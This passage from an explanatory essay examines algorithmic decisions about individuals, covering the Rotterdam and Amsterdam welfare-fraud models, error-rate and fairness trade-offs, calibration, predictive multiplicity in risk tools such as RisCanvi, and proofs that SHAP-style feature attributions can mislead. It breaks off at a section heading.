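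Testing a model for fairness on the same data doesn't solve the problem. *How to be fair?* criticises the habit of choosing a fairness measure, minimising it and declaring the model fair when the data come from a biased process.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Outsiders rarely obtain both a model and its training data, but they did in the Dutch city of Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk. Officials ranked everyone by score, treated the top 10% as high-risk and investigated about 1,000 people a year on average. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, and small errors led to cuts in benefits and large repayment demands.

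Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how journalists sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. Only Rotterdam released its code. It also handed over the list of variables, internal evaluations, a handbook for its data scientists and, after about a year, the model itself. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. According to the Lighthouse Reports methodology, the journalists found rows of real data in the charts' source code, with no names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam confirmed that it had disclosed the rows by accident. The Markup's *it takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out that six years had passed since the city began using the model.

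The model takes 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. It consists of 500 decision trees with up to nine questions each, and each new tree corrects errors made by the earlier ones. It was trained on data about people the city had already investigated, labeled as fraud or no fraud. The fraud label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception.

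These people were an unrepresentative sample of welfare recipients. About half of them had a fraud label, while investigations of randomly chosen recipients found violations in only about 21% of cases. The data also included just 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of that size would have had about 880. Yet age was the most important variable in the model, with nearly three times the impact of the next one. Even if the 52 had been a random sample, an estimate of the fraud rate among people under 27 could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. The shortage left the model with very little data on young people, though Lighthouse Reports did not establish that it raised their scores.

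Rotterdam ranked people against each other, so the excess of fraud labels would not have changed who was at the top if it had raised everyone's score equally. But the excess may have differed between groups, because of how the city had selected people to investigate. It used random checks, anonymous tips, the model's own scores and "theme investigations" of particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Suppose tips uncover a violation in 60% of cases and theme investigations in 30%, for men and women alike. If two thirds of the women but only one third of the men were selected through tips, and the rest through theme investigations, the data would show violations for 50% of women and 40% of men. The model would then rate women as riskier only because of how the city chose whom to investigate. These percentages are invented, since nobody outside the city knows how each person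 in the data was selected.

To see how the model treated different groups, the journalists made copies of the training data that differed only in the trait they were testing. To test for gender differences, they scored everyone once as a man and once as a woman.

| Comparison | Relative chance of a high-risk score |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| Poor and good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Mothers in financial difficulty and the lowest-scoring profile of men | Almost 3 times |
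| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

Some people in these copies may have had combinations of traits that don't occur in real life. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial data with similar patterns and got mostly similar results. Rotterdam withheld the fraud labels, again citing privacy, so the journalists could not check whether the higher-scoring groups broke the rules more often or whether the model was wrong about them more often. The tests show that the model treated these traits as signs of risk, but not how much of that came from real differences and how much from skewed selection.

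Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. Its code contained a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. The city had changed the model's variables four times before suspending the model in 2021. External auditors had found that residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

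Amsterdam later tried to avoid these problems with a simpler model of 15 features, also trained on past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", compared with about 7% of people flagged under the city's existing process. Unlike Rotterdam, Amsterdam used a fixed threshold, so scores that were too high meant too many investigations. Lighthouse Reports found that the first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city gave some training cases more weight and others less, and the gap nearly disappeared on the test data. In a live pilot in 2023, the bias reversed, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the city shelved the model.

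### What an affected person can use

Journalists investigating Rotterdam's model found that young people were missing from the training data by counting the people under 27 and comparing the number with public statistics. They did not need an attribution method. A 25-year-old whom the model had flagged could use this finding as grounds for a review, because it casts doubt on the model's estimates for everyone that age. The finding would not prove that this person's score was too high.

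A faulty label can be stronger evidence. If one of the three defaults in the group of ten is false, correcting it raises the estimate to 0.80, and the lender's own rule approves the loan. The refused applicant will have difficulty finding the error, because they have no access to the other borrower's file and that borrower has no reason to contact them.

A list of the ten borrowers would seldom help the applicant, who could not check whether they repaid. Seven repaid loans and three defaults are also not evidence of a mistake. If the model is a neural network, training it again might produce a different list. The list would also disclose ten people's financial histories to someone with no right to them. Removing the names may not be enough, since a combination of income, address history and missed payments can identify a person.

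Summary figures are safer and often more useful. The applicant could ask how many similar people were in the training data, how many of them repaid, who recorded the outcomes and what the lender did about earlier refusals. But totals can disclose individual outcomes when groups are small, for example when all three borrowers in a group defaulted. Amsterdam compromised by running the journalists' tests on its own data and returning only aggregate results. This required trust in the city, which did not fully reproduce its earlier data and results when it reran parts of its analysis.

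An independent examiner with access to the records could check the labels without passing anyone's details to the applicant. For the group of ten, the examiner would have to open three loan files.

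## What accuracy and error figures say about one person's case

Even a model trained on correct records will be wrong about some people. Developers estimate how often by testing the model on people whose outcomes they know but whose records they left out of the training data. Suppose the invented lender once approved 1,000 applicants regardless of their scores, so it knows which of them repaid.

| Score | Applicants | Repaid | Defaulted |
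|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 255 | 45 |
| 0.73 | 200 | 146 | 54 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

With its usual threshold of 0.80, the lender would have approved the 700 people in the first two rows and refused the other 300. Accuracy is the share of people for whom the decision matches the outcome. The two match for the 635 people who repaid and would have been approved, and for the 104 who defaulted and would have been refused, so accuracy is 73.9%.

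A false positive is a person the model wrongly flags as a risk, here a refused applicant who would have repaid. A false negative is an approved applicant who defaults. The false positive rate is the share of good borrowers the lender refuses, 196 out of 831, or 24%. The false negative rate is the share of defaulters it approves, 65 out of 169, or 38%.

Of the 300 refused applicants, 196 would have repaid, so the chance that a refusal is wrong is 65%. Statisticians call this the false discovery rate. It is much higher than the false positive rate, which is easily mistaken for it.

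### How the threshold trades one error for another

With a lower threshold, the lender refuses fewer good borrowers and approves more defaulters. The profits below assume, as before, that the lender earns €1,000 on each repaid loan and loses €4,000 on each default.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 83.1% | 6% | 70% | €305,000 |
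| 0.80 | 73.9% | 24% | 38% | €375,000 |
| 0.90 | 52.9% | 54% | 12% | €300,000 |

The most accurate of these thresholds isn't the most profitable, because accuracy counts every error equally, while the lender loses more on a default than on a wrongful refusal. In choosing the threshold, the lender also chooses how to weigh the errors. Its calculation doesn't include the applicant's loss from a refusal.

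A model can also have high accuracy and detect very little. A lender that approved all 1,000 applicants would also be right in 83.1% of cases. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found the same problem in RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Its accuracy was 71.5% for 1,881 people released in 2019. But only 29% of them returned to prison for a new crime within five years, so rating everyone as safe would have been about 71% accurate. RisCanvi missed 84% of those who returned.

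### A refusal that is probably wrong about the person

A model is calibrated if the share of people with a given score who have the predicted outcome equals that score. The invented model is calibrated, since 146 of the 200 people with a score of 0.73, or 73%, repaid. The refused applicant's unrounded score is 0.731, so about 731 of every 1,000 people refused with this score would have repaid.

Approving all 1,000 would still cost the lender €345,000, because it would earn €731,000 on the repaid loans and lose €1,076,000 on the defaults. The refusal therefore follows the lender's policy, even though it is more likely than not to be wrong about this applicant.

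It is also doubtful whether 0.73 is the applicant's own probability of repaying. Suppose the lender adds time in the current job as a feature and finds that it divides the 200 people into two equal groups. In one group 90 of 100 repaid, and in the other 56 of 100 did. A model that gave these groups scores of 0.90 and 0.56 would also be calibrated, and it would approve or refuse the applicant by a wide margin, depending on their time in the job. Even a model that gave everyone a score of 0.831 would be calibrated.

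*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) discusses a question from the statistician Philip Dawid: was Angelina Jolie right to read a breast cancer risk figure as her individual risk? The paper points out that calibration describes sets of predictions, and that a model calibrated for every possible combination of decisions would have to separate the two outcomes perfectly. It suggests judging a single decision by the reasons or rule behind it, as legal and ethical reasoning often does.

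This is a reasonable defence of the lender, which makes thousands of loans and can expect its errors to average out. It helps the applicant less, because they apply only once. The applicant can still ask whether the rule used correct data and whether a better feature was available.

### Why error rates differ between groups

An overall error rate can conceal large differences between groups, and the size and even the direction of a difference depend on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version of Smart Check, the model with which Amsterdam hoped to select welfare applications for investigation:

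| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but by the fourth, a flag was more often wrong for a Dutch applicant. The percentages imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones had the label "investigation-worthy", and this difference is why the fourth measure conflicts with the first three.

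The same conflict arises with calibrated scores. Suppose a lender's model gives only two scores, 0.90 and 0.60, and is calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people each. The higher score goes to 800 people in the first group and 400 in the second. If the lender refuses everyone with a score of 0.60, it refuses 120 of the 840 good borrowers in the first group (14%) and 360 of the 720 in the second (50%), even though 60% of the people with that score are good borrowers in both groups.

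Calibration and equal error rates can both hold only if the groups have the same rate of repayment or the model predicts perfectly. Otherwise, no model can achieve full equality on every measure, though a poor model may have room to improve on several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

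Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening of welfare applications from its caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications it investigates, and an investigation can delay payments that people need. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

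The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model that learns an effect for each feature and adds the effects up. Staff could see how much an applicant's assets or number of registered addresses had contributed to the score. The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

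The city also had to define fairness, and it chose to equalise the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged (the second measure in the table above). It reasoned that a wrongful investigation does harm and that the groups should bear this burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency.

The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, did not. The council's comments led the city to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022 the council still called on the city to end the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using the algorithm was disproportionate.

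In the first test, the model scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and men 14% more likely than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

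The developers then reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse among the remaining cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between risk and features correlated with nationality. The two groups' shares of wrongly flagged people became almost equal, but the gap in their false discovery rates grew. The gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not examined, also grew.

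In the live pilot in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly led to more investigations, and the chance of an investigation finding something barely changed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. The large share of investigation-worthy cases in the training data had pushed the scores up, and Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low for those scores. A higher threshold could have fixed that, but it would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

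Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the final evaluation found the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports' less favourable account has better support, because it is based on counts of correct and incorrect flags that the city supplied, while the platform publishes no figures.

The platform also calls the bias analysis inconclusive, which is plausible for a pilot of this size. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 120 of 800 men and 146 of 800 women. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time even if men and women were equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

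The project team wanted about 12 more months of testing. Its manager, Paul de Koning, told reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. In November 2023, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

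Caseworkers took over screening again, although the city had measured their bias and not corrected it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this also meant choosing a biased process. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, made the more basic criticism that equal results for migrants overall don't guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in one postal code. Each further division leaves fewer people to calculate an error rate from, and the rate becomes meaningless long before the group is down to one applicant.

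### Model cards and public registers

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, training data and test results, ideally with separate results for different groups. A public algorithm register lists the systems that government bodies use. The Netherlands has a national one, the Algorithm Register. Its page on Smart Check is titled *Researchworthiness*, an automatic translation of the Dutch for "worth investigating".

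The page describes the model's purpose, its data sources, the impact assessments and the three employees who handle a flagged application before a final decision. It gives no error rate for any group and no results from the pilot. The city last updated the page in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the project. The page lists the model as out of use but still says that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it assesses applications better than staff do. A resident who relied on the register would not learn that the pilot did not confirm either claim.

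Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights organisation, used the register, other public documents and news reports to examine the ten largest municipalities in the Netherlands. It concluded that public information about their algorithms is inadequate. When it requested the impact assessments under the freedom of information law, eight of the ten missed the legal deadline.

Even a complete model card could not show whether a particular flag was a mistake, because its error figures are averages. A Dutch applicant with a faultless application could learn from it that the first version of Smart Check flagged about one in four such applicants. An investigator could learn that about four in ten flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, which is a good reason not to treat a flag as evidence of fraud.

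### Equally accurate models that disagree

A lender that publishes its error rates may give the impression that its model is the only one with those rates. Usually many others would do about as well. Suppose the invented lender had trained on a slightly different set of past loans and obtained this formula:

z = 1.4 + 0.04 × income − 3 × share of credit limit used − 0.3 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

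The average applicant has a z of 3.04 under both formulas. The refused applicant has a z of 1.4 under the new one, which gives a probability of 0.802, just enough for approval. People with no missed payments score slightly lower than before, so a few of them would now be refused. If both formulas make the same number of errors, the lender has no reason based on accuracy to prefer either one.

Equally accurate models can give the same person different results, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, trace it to the many choices developers make, such as which features and past cases to include, which type of model to train and which random numbers to start from. Equally accurate models can also give the same results while relying on different information. Black and colleagues cite two credit models with identical predictions,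 one based on gender and the other on income and tax payments.

Better accuracy limits how often two models can disagree, but it doesn't eliminate disagreement. When two models give one person different yes-or-no results, exactly one of them is wrong, so two models that are each wrong about 5% of people can disagree about at most 10%. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, finds that models can disagree more when they make more errors. Black and colleagues add that developers often improve accuracy by using more complex models, which are more sensitive to chance in training. Switching to a more accurate type of model can therefore increase disagreement.

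There are several ways to measure it:

- Ambiguity is the share of people whose result would change under at least one of the competing models.
- Discrepancy is the largest share whose results would change if the decision-maker switched to one particular competitor.
- Pairwise agreement is the chance that two models picked at random give the same person the same result.
- The viable prediction range is the span from the lowest to the highest score that the competing models give one person.

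Ambiguity, the share of people whose result depends on which model is chosen, can differ a lot from discrepancy, the largest share whose result changes when one model replaces another. Suppose ten models assess 100 applicants, and each model refuses one applicant whom the other nine approve. Any two models agree about 98 people, yet ten people have a result that depends on the choice of model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended the measures from yes-or-no results to risk scores in medicine, lending and criminal justice. It found the highest ambiguity in one dataset and the highest discrepancy in another. The results also depended on the performance measure used to decide which models counted as competitors.

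### How many people get conflicting results

Singh and Castillo built alternatives to RisCanvi from the records of more than 17,500 prison releases. They kept 78 simple points-based models with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. For people released in 2019, two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, so for roughly 30% the result would have depended on which model the prison service used. Most of these people were close to the threshold.

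The models could have disagreed much more often than they did. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Ten models that are each wrong about 30% of people could agree in as few as 53% of comparisons, if exactly three of them are wrong about each person. In the Catalan data, the models mostly made the same mistakes, even though their weights varied considerably.

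Earlier studies often found more disagreement, including on data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements may have narrowed the choice of models, since they accepted only those in which worse indicators never lower the risk score. They also searched for a limited time, so the 78 models are a sample of the possible ones and 30% is probably an underestimate.

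Models appear to disagree much more when scores are finer. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, trained two models to predict admission to a selective American university, one on a single year of applications and the other on two. The models performed about equally well but put 73.2% of 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The average difference was one and a half tenths.

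For each application, Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of the two scores the admissions officers saw. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The officers also read essays and other material, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone.

The result is encouraging for human review, but the effect could still be large enough to matter. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the margin of error includes an increase of about one percentage point, so the higher score might have improved their chances by as much as a quarter. Where a lender approves or refuses loans without human review, a different score can change the decision directly.

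### Whether this makes a decision arbitrary

Black and colleagues ask why a person should have to accept a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved them. Accuracy can't justify the refusal, because the other model is just as accurate. Black and colleagues distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody considered or perhaps even noticed, from a random one, which someone deliberately left to chance. By this definition, a lender that deploys the first model it finds with good accuracy has chosen arbitrarily.

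The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom Black and colleagues discuss, argues that nobody is entitled to one particular model over an equally accurate alternative. Kim is responding to people who object when an employer switches to a less discriminatory model, but the argument also counts against a refused applicant who objects that an equally accurate model would have accepted them. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman hold that arbitrariness becomes a problem only when the same model shuts a person out everywhere. If lenders use different models, multiplicity becomes an advantage, because an applicant whom one lender refuses may succeed with another.

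Creel and Hellman's argument works best for loans, where people can apply to other lenders. An Amsterdam resident can ask only one city for welfare, and a prisoner in Catalonia can't choose another prison service. Kim's argument shows that the applicant can't demand approval merely because some model would have approved the application. It doesn't settle whether the lender should have checked for disagreement between models before deciding, or whether such disagreement is grounds for reversing a refusal.

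Several replies are available to a decision-maker that knows about the conflict. For the invented applicant, with scores of 0.731 and 0.802 from the two models, they lead to different results:

| Reply | Result for the applicant |
|---|---|
| Average the two scores | 0.767, refused |
| Pick a model at random | An even chance of approval |
| Abstain when the models disagree | An employee decides |
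| Use the score most favourable to the person | 0.802, approved |
| Report the disagreement | The original refusal, with a note that another model would have approved |

Averaging many models makes a result depend less on chance in training, but the combined model is harder to interpret, and someone still has to decide which models to include. Abstaining sends the uncertain cases to people, which takes time. In the Catalan data, a rule that required all 78 models to agree would have sent about three in ten cases to staff. Reporting the disagreement takes little work and doesn't change the decision, but it gives a reviewer a reason to look more closely. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* notes that conflicts between models can expose mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed.

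Singh and Castillo recommend giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with a single model of the same type, this reduced the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders rated likely to reoffend, from 43% to 28%, but increased the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two groups, changed little, from 70.0% to 70.6%. Much of the effect therefore resembles that of a more lenient threshold, and the main argument for the rule is the legal one. A lender that approved anyone whom at least one model approved would likewise accept more borrowers who default.

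None of these replies helps people whom every model misjudges. *Allocation Multiplicity*, by Jain, Wang and colleagues, argues that sets of equally good models are less beneficial than they seem, partly because structural biases can lead all of them to treat some qualified people as risky. Models may also agree and still be wrong if they share faulty training labels or a false input. If the applicant's missed payment belongs to someone with the same name, both of the lender's models count it against the applicant, and both the original score and the average of 0.767 are too low.

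## Why explanations of complex models can mislead

In the invented lender's formula, each extra €1,000 of income adds 0.04 to z for every applicant. The refused applicant's income has an attribution of −0.40 and is €10,000 below average, so anyone who knows both figures can work out exactly how much a raise would change z. This calculation no longer works when a feature's effect can change direction, as it can in a neural network or a large collection of decision trees.

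Suppose the lender uses a more flexible program to fit the effect of income. Up to an income of 60, each €1,000 still adds 0.04, but each €1,000 beyond that subtracts 0.02. The program might learn this if the few high earners among past borrowers happened to default often. An applicant with an income of 70 gets 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2 from income, while the average applicant gets 2.0, so the attribution is +0.2. An income of 80 would bring only 2.0, so earning more would lower the score, but the applicant will probably conclude from the positive attribution that it would help.

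The attribution is correct as a comparison with the average applicant, but it doesn't depend on the slope of the curve at 70. Very different curves can lead to the same number:

| Effect of income on z (all rise by 0.04 per €1,000 at first) | At 50 | At 70 | Attribution at 70 | At 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.02 per €1,000 from 60 | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 2.0 |
| Stays level from 55 | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 2.2 |
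| Rises by only 0.01 per €1,000 from 50 | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 2.3 |
| Falls by 0.04 per €1,000 from 60 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.6 |

In the last row the attribution is zero, yet a raise to 80 would lower the applicant's score by 0.4. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the measured benefit. That conclusion doesn't follow, because changing a feature can still change the output when its attribution is zero, as the last row shows.

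### Attributions that do no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any person and any feature if the model is flexible enough. Their theorem covers every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The attribution a method gives feature j is Φⱼ(f, μ, x), where f is the model, x is the person and μ is the baseline, which can be one reference person or a group.

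A method is complete if the attributions add up to the gap between the person's score and the average score in the baseline:

Σ Φⱼ(f, μ, x) = f(x) − average of f over μ

Linearity concerns models that add up separate effects, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … A method is linear if each feature in such a model gets the attribution it would get if its own effect were the whole model:

Φⱼ(f, μ, x) = Φ(fⱼ, μⱼ, xⱼ)

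For an additive model, the only attribution that satisfies these properties is the feature's effect for this person minus its average effect in the baseline, which is 2.2 − 2.0 in the table.

Bilodeau and colleagues then treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. The user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the model responds when one feature changes by up to some amount δ, for example "more income raises the score" and "more income lowers it". F₀ is the set of models that fit the first hypothesis, and F₁ the set that fit the second. A test h takes the attribution and gives the probability that the user rejects the first hypothesis. The quality of the test depends on how it does in the worst case:

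specificity = lowest value of 1 − h(Φ(f, μ, x)) over all f in F₀

sensitivity = lowest value of h(Φ(f, μ, x)) over all f in F₁

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has a specificity of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.5. With a biased coin, one goes up and the other goes down, but the sum is still 1. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any way of using its output,

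specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Two curves from the table show why. One falls after 60 and the other keeps rising, but both have an attribution of +0.2, so the user has to treat them alike. A user who answers "more income lowers the score" with probability t is right about the falling curve with probability t and about the rising one with probability 1 − t. The general proof shows that such a pair always exists, because one can keep a model's behaviour near the person the same and change it further away until the average over the baseline gives any chosen attribution.

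The theorem has two assumptions:

- The feature can vary on both sides of the person's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in the chosen way near the person and follow simple bent lines elsewhere.

Neural networks of ordinary size meet the second assumption, while linear models don't, so the theorem does not apply to the lender's original formula.

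It is also a worst-case result, because it requires the test to work for every model in the set. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate what happens on average in a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of these models.

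For very small changes in a feature, the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature correctly predicts how the output will change. SHAP and integrated gradients can get even these changes wrong, because they depend on the model's behavior for people in the baseline who may be very different from the person the decision is about.

### The experiments on eight datasets

Models trained on real data may behave better than the theorem allows for, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran tests on five tabular datasets (including one on credit approval) and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and explained the predictions for 20 test cases. They checked whether the attributions could be used to tell if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To get the true answers, they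 changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the network on the altered cases.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular data, probably because the networks trained on these data were fairly simple. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

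The experiment probably understates how well SHAP can answer the question about direction. It treated a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would help, regardless of whether the person was above or below average. By that rule, the refused applicant's −0.40 for income would mean that a higher income hurts, although it helps in the lender's linear formula. The test of sensitivity has a similar weakness, because an applicant with exactly average income gets an attribution of zero however much income matters. These weaknesses would also explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its mean, since nobody can be below the minimum. On a nearly linear model, a user who takes the baseline into account could therefore do better than these results. The theorem is unaffected, because it covers every way of using the attribution.

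### When an explanation narrows down what the model does

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) requires much less of an explanation. Applicants already know their own result, so the test is whether the explanation lets them rule out anything about the results other people would get.

Let F be the set of models the applicant considers possible, f the lender's model and x₀ the applicant's features. Günther and colleagues define two smaller sets:

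F_predict = all models in F that give x₀ the same score as f

F_explain = all models in F_predict for which the lender's explanation would also be correct

The explanation is informative if, for n people drawn at random, there is some chance that a model in F_predict could give them a set of scores that no model in F_explain could. Otherwise, every set of scores that was possible before the explanation is still possible afterwards, and the explanation is uninformative.

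A small addition to the lender's formula can make an explanation fail even this test. Suppose the model also adds 0.001 × sin(1000 × income) to z. This term changes nobody's z by more than 0.001, but the slope for income, which was 0.04, can now be anywhere from −0.96 to 1.04, depending on the applicant's income. An applicant who can't rule out such terms learns nothing from the slope about anyone else's score.

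Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four kinds of explanation. One of them, the anchor, consists of a rule, such as "at least one missed payment and more than 45% of the limit used", and the rule's precision. Precision is the share of people covered by the rule who get the same result as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the applicant knows the model is |
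|---|---|---|
| Slope for each feature | Any smooth function, even one with limited slopes | A function whose slopes are limited and change only gradually |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Some counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
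| Nearest counterfactual | – | Any of these |

SHAP values can mislead when the model is a deep tree, because such a tree can score tiny groups of people separately. The applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's average score and on its scores for combinations that share at least one value with the applicant, such as the same income. A deep enough tree can give any finite group of other people any scores without changing the applicant's SHAP values. A tree with K levels of questions can give at most 2ᴷ different scores, so it cannot give everyone in a larger group a different score.

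The result holds even for additive models in which each feature's effect is a tree of any depth. SHAP then gives the exact contribution of each feature, but the applicant learns the value of the income curve only at their own income.

The nearest counterfactual is more informative because it describes a whole region of inputs. If no change smaller than an extra €10,000 of income would have reversed the refusal, then everyone closer to the applicant than that is also refused. However, most programs search by trial and error, so the counterfactual they find may not be the nearest. Without a guarantee that it is, the applicant knows only that one particular set of inputs leads to approval. An anchor with a precision of 100% also describes a whole region, and is informative for trees of any depth, because everyone it covers gets the same result.

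Günther and colleagues prove that the explanations in the middle column remain uninformative even when collected for any finite number of people, provided any anchors don't overlap. A consumer organisation with 10,000 applicants' SHAP values still could not rule out with certainty any set of scores for other people, unless it knew something about the model's complexity.

This result concerns only what can be concluded with certainty. The 10,000 explanations might still make some models much more probable than others, a question Günther and colleagues leave to future research. Their results are also limited to tabular data, and they consider post-hoc explanations useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

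Under both theorems, a SHAP value can still correctly explain why an applicant scored lower than the baseline, which is all that some refusal letters try to do. The mistake is using it to predict what the model would do with different inputs. Both theorems hold even when the lender is honest and calculates everything exactly. A dishonest lender adds a further problem, because it can obtain harmless-looking explanations for a biased model.

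### Similar applicants with different explanations

Complex models can also lead to very different explanations for nearly identical people. The tiny wave in the lender's formula can change the slope for income from 1.04 to −0.96 when income rises by about €3. One applicant would learn that more income helps a great deal and the other that it hurts, although their scores are practically the same.

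Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that such instability is worse than no explanation in institutions that must reason consistently, because it gives a false impression of transparency. Leonelli regards the instability as an unavoidable result of approximating a complex function with a simple one. That claim is too strong, because the instability depends on the function. In the lender's original formula, a €3 difference in income changes the attribution by about 0.0001. If a model's slopes change only gradually, explanations based on them can't change abruptly.

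An unstable explanation may also be accurate. The wave slopes upwards at one income and downwards at an income €3 higher, so smoothing the explanation would hide a fault that the developer ought to remove from the model.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to ask and then running the model to find the answer. For example, the applicant with an income of 70 wants to know whether earning 80 would help. The lender can change only the income and recalculate the score, which takes a single run and needs no attribution method.

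Broader questions take more runs of the model. To establish that a feature has no effect anywhere within a range, the lender has to try many values and could still miss a narrow spike in the output between two of them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that testing random values works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, because a spike of a given height then has a minimum width. Their example tests whether changing ten features by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 runs, the test detects such an effect more than 90% of the time and never reports one that doesn't exist. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

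A computer can run a typical credit model 20,000 times quickly, so computing time is a minor obstacle. Access is a bigger one, since the lender controls the model and the applicant may not know what to ask. Someone who doesn't suspect that the score falls when income rises above 60 has no reason to check for it.

### Publishing a guarantee with the explanation

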